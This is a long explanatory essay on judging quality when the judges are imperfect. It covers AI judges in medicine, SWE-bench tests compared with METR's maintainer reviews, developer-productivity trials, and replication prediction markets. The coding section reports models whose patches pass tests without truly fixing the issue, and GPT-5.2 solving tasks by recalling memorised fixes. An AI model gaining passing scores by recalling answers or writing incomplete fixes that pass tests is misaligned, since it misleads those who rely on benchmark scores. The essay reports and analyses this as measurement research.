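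Some benefits take much longer to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the tool prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had missed it, the boy might still have seemed fine two weeks later. Untreated high blood pressure may also do no noticeable harm for years.

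The tool also can't help patients when clinicians ignore its advice. Physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the trial and judged about 92% of the advice safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. A patient's outcome depends on the advice, the clinician's response and the illness, so doctors could rate good advice highly even if it changes outcomes little.

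### What doctors and outcomes can correct

Doctors can correct an AI judge's overall leniency for much less than it would cost them to rate every answer. At the Rwandan study's prices, having a doctor rate 3,000 answers would cost about $27,500. Having Claude score them all and a doctor rate a random 200 to correct Claude's average would cost about $2,200. This correction wouldn't identify the answers that contain demographic bias, because the AI judge gives nearly every answer the top mark. A doctor would still have to read the answers to find them.

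Patients' outcomes can reveal when doctors share a mistaken belief about what helps patients. The protocol for another Rwandan study, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, describes one way to use them. Doctors first judge from the consultation transcript alone whether a health worker or a language model was right to refer a patient. They then judge the decision again with information from 5 or 14 days later. For example, a patient sent home with apparent indigestion may turn out to have appendicitis. A reasonable decision can look careless once a doctor knows it turned out badly, so the second judgement needs some care.

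Observing outcomes costs more than collecting ratings because someone has to wait and then contact each patient, but testing whether doctors' ratings predict outcomes need not require 139,000 people. The Kenyan trial recorded 196 treatment failures, and a random sample of 2,000 visits would include only about 42 of them. Researchers could instead give physicians the notes from all 196, mixed with 400 from patients who recovered, without revealing which were which. At $9.17 per rating, this would cost about $5,500. If the physicians rated both sets equally highly, their ratings would be a poor guide to short-term treatment failure.

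## Code: automated tests, maintainers' reviews and developers' own estimates

Anyone can run a program and see within seconds whether it gives the right result, so AI companies score code mostly with automated tests. But true quality also depends on how easily other programmers can read and change the code, which they will have to do for years. A project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes it accepts, are best placed to judge that.

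### How SWE-bench Verified scores a patch

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem began as an issue, a bug report or request that someone later resolved. For example, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that a function for solving equations of the form *x*ⁿ = *a* (mod *p*) missed the root *x* = 0 when *a* was a multiple of *p*. The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

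The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. For example, one might compute the roots of *x*⁵ = 289 (mod 17) and check that 0 is among them. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

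OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company built SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark, with three engineers on each problem, and kept those that seemed clear and fairly tested. Companies then reported scores on the new benchmark for nearly every major model.

### What maintainers would accept

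In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of these tests with maintainers' decisions. It recruited four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) and gave them 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. The maintainers reviewed each patch as if someone had submitted it to their project, and either accepted it or asked for changes. METR did not tell them who or what had written the patches.

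Maintainers' judgments are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged into their code. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests.

Maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the tests' scores after the adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below without it. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

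Dividing by 0.68 is correct if all the human patches deserved acceptance and the maintainers never accepted a bad patch. More generally, if maintainers accept a share *s* of good patches and a share *f* of bad ones, and a share *q* of patches is good, then

acceptance rate = *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*)

Maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. If they accept 68% of good patches (*s* = 0.68) and no bad ones (*f* = 0), 57% of those patches were good. If they also accept 10% of bad patches (*f* = 0.10), the estimate falls to (0.39 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10), or 50%.

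The value of *s* is also uncertain. If projects have raised their standards since they merged the human patches, some of the rejections were deserved, and the adjustment gives the models too much credit. But if maintainers recognised patches already in their code and approved them for that reason, 68% is too high and the models deserve more credit. Even if neither happened, a sample of 47 patches gives a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 81%. Across that range, the gap remains large, at about 16 to 30 points. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty, so the reported gap looks more precise than it is.

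METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of human patches met this standard, so the adjustment was smaller, and the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch. Some patches didn't fix the reported problem, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

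Tests are meant to catch patches that don't fix the problem, and more thorough tests could catch more of them. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of rejections to such errors. But the tests were never meant to measure style, so better tests would close only part of the gap.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus had a similar acceptance rate to 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models.

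### Whether the two scores are drawing together

The five models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so METR could also check whether the gap shrank as models improved. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The table shows how this result changes depending on which data are included. A positive number in its third column means the gap widened.

| Data | Average gap (points) | Change in gap per year | Standard error of the change |
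|---|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 | +9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 | +15.5 | 4.6 |
| State-of-the-art models only | 20.6 | +4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |

The gap appears in every row, but the evidence for a trend in it is weak. With all five models included, the 95% interval for the yearly change runs from about 1 point of narrowing to 20 points of widening. Without GPT-5, which was not state of the art on this benchmark, the data are compatible with almost any trend. The standard errors also don't account for the chance that five other models would have given a different slope. METR calls the trend suggestive at most.

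The gap in points between the tests' and maintainers' scores probably widened, but passing the tests may have been about as good a sign of a mergeable patch in late 2025 as in mid-2024. The adjusted and unadjusted trends imply that the tests' scores rose by about 28 points a year. If maintainers had always approved the same share of passing patches, about 57% after adjustment, their score would have risen by about 16 points a year and the gap would have widened by about 12. The observed widening was slightly smaller, at 9.6 points a year.

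Unlike in most comparisons across time, the same maintainers reviewed old and new models' patches during the same study, and METR found no sign that they became stricter or more lenient as they went along. A rise in standards like the one among Arena's voters therefore can't explain the result.

### What the maintainer study leaves out

METR's main caveat is that each model had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments. Many complaints about style would probably disappear after one round of feedback, or if the developer's instructions had described the project's conventions. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

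The reviews also didn't fully match real conditions. The issues were old, and the maintainers couldn't run the automated checks they normally rely on. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covered one benchmark and one set-up for running the models, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now a year old.

Joel Becker, one of the researchers, wrote on X that gaps of this kind close quickly. By METR's rough estimate, Claude 4.5 Sonnet could solve half of the tasks that take a person 50 minutes when its work is judged by automated tests, but only half of 8-minute tasks when it is judged by maintainers. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every three to six months, as Becker assumes, they would make up a sevenfold shortfall in 8 to 17 months. That is a good reason to expect better patches soon, but the two scores won't necessarily meet,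 because test scores will rise in the meantime too.

### Tests that reject correct patches

METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 failing patches covering 27 issues. Only one of the issues (3.7%) had a valid patch.

A month earlier, OpenAI had published an audit that found far more errors. It examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In the SymPy problem, for example, the human fix resolved three issues and the tests cover all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. Models often fixed that issue correctly and failed anyway. In another problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so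 a correct patch that uses a different name fails.

Both results could be right. OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, which are the most likely to have unfair tests. Its 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, compared with the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research institute, had estimated. A patch that fails a flawed test can still be wrong, since a model can misunderstand a badly described problem. METR's sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. If maintainers would have accepted 19% of all failing patches, METR's gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12. The tests were probably too generous overall, but 27 issues are too few to show by how much.

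OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers. The projects are public, and models train on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recite details of particular human fixes, in Gemini's case from little more than the task's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

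Flawed tests and memorised answers make high scores hard to interpret. If no one could pass the 82 flawed problems honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. So close to that limit, a model that remembers what the tests require can outscore one that writes better code.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. Models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of those tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The true number could be higher, because nobody re-examined the tasks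 that the filter didn't flag.

This time the auditors also looked for tests that were too weak. The engineers named low coverage, which lets an incomplete fix pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents in 4.1%. Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancel in a model's total score, but the individual patches are still misgraded. If 30% of tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be sound work, but the score doesn't separate them from incomplete fixes, lucky guesses and remembered answers. OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and trained people grade, as in GDPval.

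### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Programmers also judge AI tools by how much time they seem to save. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested such judgements in a randomised trial at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it.

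The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer). If a task took 119 minutes with AI, it would have taken about 100 without it, but the developers' estimate implies 149. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively, so adding their forecasts would not have made the estimate more accurate.

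The developers reported their own completion times, with screen recordings as a partial check. But to report a time, they only had to know how long a task had taken. To estimate AI's effect, they also had to imagine how long the same task would have taken without it. Assigning tasks by coin flip let the study estimate the effect without relying on those guesses. The developers' predicted times correlated with the actual ones at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they were wrong about whether AI helped.

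The slowdown was measured among developers who knew their code extremely well, on projects with strict standards, using tools from early 2025. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the figure to unfamiliar or newly started projects, or to later tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). It considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

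For example, suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for three of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the results will show no saving.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that participants can't choose, and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. It also plans to use questionnaires, although the first trial gave reason to doubt them. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they produced with AI rather than how much faster they worked, because people may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. This question is better, but no one has yet checked the answers against measured value. If developers' belief in a 20% time saving turns out to be accurate today,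 the tools may have improved without developers becoming better judges.

### Merge and revert rates in companies

Companies have records of what happens to code after someone writes it. A developer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, and the team merges or declines it. If merged code causes trouble, someone may revert (undo) the change. Merge and revert rates are easy to track, and revert rates reflect how the code turned out more closely than any score given in advance.

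*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests that were merged fell from 91% to 85%, while the share that were reverts fell slightly.

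The merge rate is weak evidence of quality here because the reviewing changed too. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote any comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. An 85% merge rate under this system could reflect better or worse code than 91% under the old one. Some open-source projects have even less review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anyone else, so a merge often showed only that the contributor was satisfied.

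Reverts are more informative, but the share of changes reverted can fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer made 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests. The share reverted therefore fell by about a fifth, while the company's customers faced more faulty changes in total. A faulty change is also reverted only if somebody notices the fault, and staff who read less of the code may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, which the data support, and that these measures could have missed slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

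Counting code has the same weakness. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents have more than doubled Anthropic researchers' effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree with his analysis. He assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. The assumption about conciseness may well be wrong, because developers with AI in the 2025 trial wrote 47% more lines for tasks forecast to take the same time.

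Late in the study by He and colleagues, the company began letting some changes through on AI review alone. It could have had people also review a random tenth of those changes, then compared how often changes with and without human review caused failures for customers over the following year. The difference would have measured how many of these failures human review still prevented.

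## Scientific claims both rated and priced: what a market adds

Like merged code, a published study has passed review, but nobody knows whether its result holds up until someone tries it again. Several projects have asked researchers both to rate published findings and to bet on them before another team repeated the studies on new participants, which is called replication. True quality here means whether the result recurs in the replication. That outcome doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so these projects can show what a market price adds to an average of ratings.

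### A contract that pays $1

A contract in a replication market pays $1 if the study replicates and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose one costs $0.60. A psychologist who thinks the study has an 80% chance of replicating expects the contract to pay $0.80 on average, so she buys, and her purchases push the price up. A colleague who puts the chance at 40% sells, which pushes the price down. People usually read the closing price as the market's estimate of the probability that the study will replicate.

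*Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) reports on markets in which traders bet on whether 44 studies from three leading psychology journals would replicate. A replication counted as successful if it found an effect in the original direction with a p-value below 0.05. Trading took place in two rounds of two weeks, with 47 active traders in 2012 and 45 in 2014. Each trader received $100, and nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to carry out. Before trading, participants estimated in a survey how likely each study was to replicate.

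Teams had finished 41 replications, of which 16 succeeded. If a price above 0.50 counts as a forecast of success, market forecasts were correct for 29 of the 41 (71%). The survey average was correct for 23 of 40 (58%), and giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts lowered this to 20.

Prices averaged 0.55, but only 39% of the studies replicated. Dreber and colleagues fitted a line to the results that puts the chance of replication about 17 percentage points below the price at every price level. With so few studies, this gap could have been due to chance, so they treated the prices as good estimates of probability. More data have since made the gap harder to attribute to chance.

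### Market and survey on 103 findings

In *Predicting replicability* (2021), Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled these markets with three later projects. They kept survey answers only from people who also traded, so the survey and market forecasts come from the same researchers.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 15 | 0.56 | 28 | 23 |
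| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 0.75 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 11 | 0.64 | 18 | 16 |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 0.63 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 103 | 50 | 0.63 | 75 | 68 |

The market was right about seven more findings than the survey, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.29). Its forecasts were also closer on average to the outcomes, where a successful replication counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average error was 0.384 for market prices and 0.423 for the average survey answer. But much of that difference came from how the researchers combined the survey answers. When they treated each answer as a vote for or against replication and used the share in favour as the forecast, the survey's error fell to 0.39, less than one percentage point above the market's.

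This measure also rewards exaggeration. If 70% of a group of findings replicate, a forecast of 0.7 for each has an average error of 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an average error of 0.30. Prices were more extreme than survey averages, which helped them. Rounding every survey average to 0 or 1 would have cut the survey's error to 0.34, below that of the market's prices, without adding any information. (Rounding the prices too would have cut their error to 0.27, which restores the lead of seven findings.)

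A simple rule based on the original p-value would have done about as well as the market. Findings with a p-value of 0.005 or lower replicated about 74% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest, so someone who predicted success only for the first group would have been correct about 75 times. Traders could look up the p-values, so the prices may largely reflect them. *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study of football, baseball and films, also found that simple methods performed about as well as mature markets.

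Low prices were the most useful for predicting whether a finding would replicate. Of the 31 findings priced below 0.50, 28 failed to replicate, compared with 25 of the other 72. The same people were too optimistic overall both in the market and in the survey, where their answers averaged 0.61. In the measurement model, this is a shared bias, and trading did not remove it. Selling one contract on every finding at the closing price would have made about 14 cents per contract.

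More trading would probably not have helped. About 65% of the eventual reduction in error came in the first hour and 90% within a week. After that, prices kept moving but did not become consistently more accurate. They had more or less settled at a level well above the actual replication rate.

### Polls that weight their forecasters

None of Gordon and colleagues' methods for combining the survey answers used people's records on earlier forecasts. Researchers have tested using such records to forecast world events, in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people were randomly assigned to a market or a poll and forecast 261 events. Some of the poll forecasters worked alone and others in teams.

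Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and adjusted the result for over- or underconfidence. Pavel Atanasov, who led the study, said in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* that skilled forecasters gain more weight in a market through their earnings, and that an algorithm could give them more weight in a poll.

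The teams could also discuss the questions, so weighting may not account for all of their advantage. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed this difference by collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people. Their 535 volunteers had to state a probability each time they placed an order in the market. The table shows the results for 113 questions as Brier scores, which average the squared errors. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5.

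| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market prices | 0.227 |
| Simple average of stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Weighted and adjusted probabilities | 0.210 |
| Prices and weighted probabilities combined | 0.210 |

The algorithm used only the most recent fifth of the answers. It gave accurate forecasters up to ten times the weight of inaccurate ones, then widened that difference in a further step. Finally, it pushed the average away from 50%, so that 70%, for example, became 84%, because the average is too cautious when each person has only part of the evidence.

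The weighted probabilities' lead over prices could be due to chance (*p* = 0.15), but the combination was reliably better than prices alone (*p* = 0.004), so the prices did not reflect everything the traders knew. Since the volunteers could see the current price when they stated a probability, this experiment doesn't show that a poll would do as well without a market. The 2017 experiment is better evidence on that point because its poll and market forecasters were in separate groups.

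Choosing good forecasters matters more than choosing between a market and a poll. In *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024), forecasters who had ranked in the top 2% in earlier seasons scored 0.173 in a market and 0.156 in team polls (lower is better). Crowds of other forecasters, more than three times as large, scored 0.215 and 0.203. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant.

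A market clearly forecasts better than a simple average of survey probabilities. When researchers combine the survey answers well, the market's advantage is tiny for replications and disappears or reverses for world events.

### How a price corrects itself

*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (Badulina, Shatilovich and Zhitlukhin, 2024) analyses a market in which everyone puts money into a common pool and those who bet on the right outcome share it.

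Nora thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and Paul thinks it has a 40% chance. Each has $50 and divides all of it between "yes" and "no" in proportion to those beliefs. Nora bets $40 on yes and $10 on no, while Paul bets $20 on yes and $30 on no. Yes has attracted $60 of the $100, so its price is 0.60. This is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth:

price = (Nora's share of the money × 0.8) + (Paul's share × 0.4)

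If the event happens, the $100 goes to the yes bets in proportion to their size. Nora placed two-thirds of the money bet on yes, so she gets $66.67 and Paul gets $33.33. They then trade an identical contract with the same beliefs, and its price is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or 0.67. If the event doesn't happen, Paul gets $75 and the price of the next contract falls to 0.50. An unweighted average of two raters with these beliefs stays at 0.60 either way.

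Suppose Nora is right and the event happens 80% of the time. The price then moves like this:

| Contracts settled | Times the event happened | Nora's share of the money | Price of the next contract | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 4 | 84% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 8 | 97% | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 16 | 99.9% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

In this market, nobody has to decide in advance that Nora is the better judge. Raters who share a mistake would lose money, whereas Dawid–Skene weighting can give them more influence.

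The correction depends on resolution, the event that settles the bet. Without it, a market could not move money from Paul to Nora. A company could make the same correction without a market by tracking each rater's forecasts and reweighting them after every outcome, as the polling algorithms do.

The replication markets resolved too late for this kind of learning. Traders started with equal stakes and finished trading before the results were public. They could bet more on the studies they felt sure about, but nobody had yet lost money by being too optimistic. If the same people had traded on several batches and carried over their winnings, the more sceptical traders would probably have gained influence.

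### Scores and prices compared

| | Average score | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Raters usually lose nothing by being wrong | Traders lose money or standing |
| Weighting | Equal, unless an analyst sets weights | Larger bets count for more, and past winners can bet more |
| Response to others' errors | Another rating moves the average slightly | Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can profit by moving it |
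| Resolution | None, unless someone arranges a check | An agreed event decides who is paid |
| Meaning of the number | A position on a scale | Roughly, the probability of the event |

Being able to respond to others' errors matters most when one person knows something important that the others don't. Suppose 49 researchers think a study has a 60% chance of replicating, but a fiftieth has found a serious mistake in its data and puts the chance at 10%. In a survey, her answer lowers the average from 0.60 to 0.59. In a market, she can keep selling until the price falls to 0.10 or her money runs out.

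Financial stakes may matter less than economists tend to assume. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, volunteers received a $250 gift card for forecasting on at least 25 questions, regardless of accuracy. They competed only for a place on a leaderboard and in an elite group, yet the prices from their trading were still informative.

A market price can be checked against outcomes because it implies how often an event should happen. If 100 contracts are priced at 0.63, about 63 of them should pay out. Gordon and colleagues could therefore measure the traders' optimism by comparing prices with outcomes. An average rating of 7 out of 10 for a chatbot's answers can't be checked this way, because it doesn't imply that any particular event will happen.

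### When a price settles in the wrong place

Badulina and colleagues prove that the market's forecasts approach the true probabilities over an endless series of bets if at least one trader forecasts correctly, or becomes correct quickly enough, and keeps betting a meaningful share of their wealth. The other traders can use any strategy, but no outcome's probability may shrink towards zero. The proof shows that the market's forecasts can become accurate without anyone knowing which trader is correct, but not that they can be more accurate than the best trader's.

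If no trader is right, moving money to the winners can make the price worse. Suppose the event in the example happens 60% of the time. The first price, 0.60, is right, but neither trader is. The ratio of Nora's wealth to Paul's doubles each time the event happens and falls to a third of its previous value each time it doesn't. After 60 successes and 40 failures, she has 9% of the money and the price is 0.43. The unweighted average would have stayed at 0.60. In practice a third trader might profit from correcting the error, but only if that trader has money and works out the right answer.

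Repeated trading on a single contract can also settle the price without making it correct. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets*, show that the price settles at an average of the traders' beliefs, and that the type of average depends on their attitude to risk. Under one common model of caution, it is a geometric mean, which would be about 0.62 for Nora and Paul. Earlier researchers found that under another model it is the wealth-weighted average, 0.60. If all the traders overestimate a study's chances by 14 points, any average of their beliefs will be too high.

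A price may not even equal the average belief, a caveat for which Gordon and colleagues cite the economist Charles Manski. Suppose 100 traders have $1 each and stake all of it on whichever side looks like better value. At a price of $0.60, 60 optimists can buy 100 yes contracts, and 40 pessimists can buy 100 no contracts at $0.40. The two sides balance, so the price stays there. It depends on how many traders are on each side, but not on how far their beliefs are from the price. If the optimists put the probability at 0.65 and the pessimists at 0.05, the average belief is 0.41. If they put it at 0.99 and 0.55, the average is 0.81, but the price is still $0.60.

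This is close to a worst case, because real traders rarely bet all their money on one contract. Dreber and colleagues consider the usual interpretation reasonably robust when traders start with equal money and make fairly small bets, as the traders in their study did.

Thin trading causes a more practical problem. Each of Dreber and colleagues' markets had about 27 active traders on average, and in a market that small, someone who wants to sell may find no buyer. The replication markets therefore used an automated market maker, a program that is always willing to trade. It sets the price from the number of yes and no contracts it has sold:

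price of yes = e^(yes/*b*) / (e^(yes/*b*) + e^(no/*b*))

With the automated market maker's liquidity parameter, *b*, set to 250, buying 100 yes contracts moves the price from 0.50 to about 0.60. A smaller *b* would let one mistaken trader swing the price, while a larger one would force traders to spend more to correct an error. Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 1,300 forecasters to a market with an automated market maker or to one where people traded only with each other. Prices were more accurate with the market maker, especially on questions that attracted few traders.

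The sponsor pays for this, and can lose up to $173 on each question if *b* is 250, contracts pay $1 and the price opens at 0.50. Some such reward for gathering information seems unavoidable. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that if a price already reflected everything there was to know, nobody could profit from gathering information, so nobody would pay to gather it, and the price would have nothing to reflect. Prices therefore have to be wrong often enough for the people who correct them to recover the cost of their information.

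The rewards in the replication markets were small. A trader with $100 who was certain of one study's outcome and bet it all at a price of 0.50 could gain at most $100. That might justify spending an hour reading the paper but hardly a week analyzing its data, which may be why the prices predicted replication no better than the p-values did.

### What a replication settles

A contract needs a clear rule for who is paid, but the rule may not settle what people want to know. Suppose a hypothesis has a 60% chance of being true, and a replication would detect a true effect 90% of the time and wrongly report a false one 2.5% of the time. The fair price of a contract that pays 1 if the replication succeeds is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.025, or 0.55. If the replication fails, the hypothesis still has about a 13% chance of being true.

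Dreber and colleagues reasoned backwards from prices in this way to estimate that the typical hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before the original study and 56% after it. In a blog post about the paper, the statistician Gelman (2015) objects that "true" and "false" are a poor way to frame such hypotheses. His objection affects what anyone can conclude from the contracts' prices, but not the contracts themselves, which pay on the result of a replication.

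The payout is a noisy measure. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) examined methods for judging replications in SCORE, a large research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. With typical sample sizes, the methods could not reliably establish whether a finding had replicated. Some traders will therefore win by luck. This matters little over hundreds of contracts, but winnings from only a few are weak evidence of skill.

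Replications are also too slow and expensive to settle most claims. SCORE sampled 3,900 papers, according to PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), but replicated only 274 effects, so at most 7% of the papers can have had a replication. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many studies and then choosing some at random to replicate. Traders would have to take every contract seriously because any might pay out. But if only one study in 20 were replicated, a trader's expected profit from researching any one of them would fall to a twentieth unless the stakes rose to match.

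### Why a product's price is different

The price of a product doesn't forecast anything, and no later event settles whether it was right. If a chatbot subscription falls from $20 a month to $10, the chatbot's answers may have become worse, or the company may have found cheaper computers or faced a new competitor. A chatbot that is free because its owner makes money from advertising may give better answers than an expensive one.

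Prices also fail to reflect quality when buyers can't judge it. George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970. Suppose half the cars for sale are worth $10,000 to a buyer and half, the "lemons", are worth $4,000. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $7,000. If the owners of good cars won't sell for less than $8,000, they withdraw, only lemons remain, and the price falls to $4,000. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) applies the argument to information, whose seller by definition knows something the buyer doesn't. The price then reflects what buyers want given the little they know, which may differ from what they would want if fully informed.

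If customers can't distinguish a medical chatbot's doctor-checked answers from a rival's unchecked ones, they won't pay extra for them, and the company may stop paying doctors to check. The owner of a good used car has the same difficulty when selling it, but someone who buys a bad car at least finds out when it breaks down. Someone who follows bad medical advice and recovers anyway may not realize the advice was bad, and may renew the subscription.

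## Markets and peer prediction for judging AI outputs

Replication markets can pay out because another team eventually repeats each study. On platforms such as Polymarket and Kalshi, people also bet on which company will have the best AI model on a given date. Some of these bets are settled using Arena's leaderboard.

For traders, "best" then means "top of the leaderboard". Suppose they all know that model B is more accurate than model A, but that voters like A's longer answers enough to give it a 5-point lead in the long run. If each rating has a standard error of 4 points, A will come top about 81% of the time, so a contract that pays $1 if A wins is worth about $0.81. Anyone who bets on B because it is more accurate will usually lose. Trading can therefore improve predictions of the votes without correcting voters' mistakes about the answers.

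The contracts also give people a reason to interfere with the vote. A model that has won half of its 10,000 votes needs only about 145 extra wins to gain 5 rating points. A trader who can recognise the model's style could cast those votes if Arena's checks did not catch them.

A market that prices the accuracy of AI outputs would need contracts that pay out based on checked answers. Most outputs have no such check, and researchers have proposed several ways to do without one.

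### Paying for reports that nobody can verify

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying people to report their beliefs when the truth can't be checked. He advises against using any of them when someone can check it. Only a small share of the reports needs checking, as in the suggestion to replicate a few randomly chosen studies from a market. A company with 1,000 legal answers could ask raters for the probability that each is correct, have lawyers check 50 at random, and pay the raters only for those 50.

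Some outputs, such as a letter of condolence, have no correct answer to check ratings against. The simplest substitute is to reward two raters when their ratings match, as a 2004 computer game did to get pictures labelled. But this can discourage raters from reporting all they know. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, for example, does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

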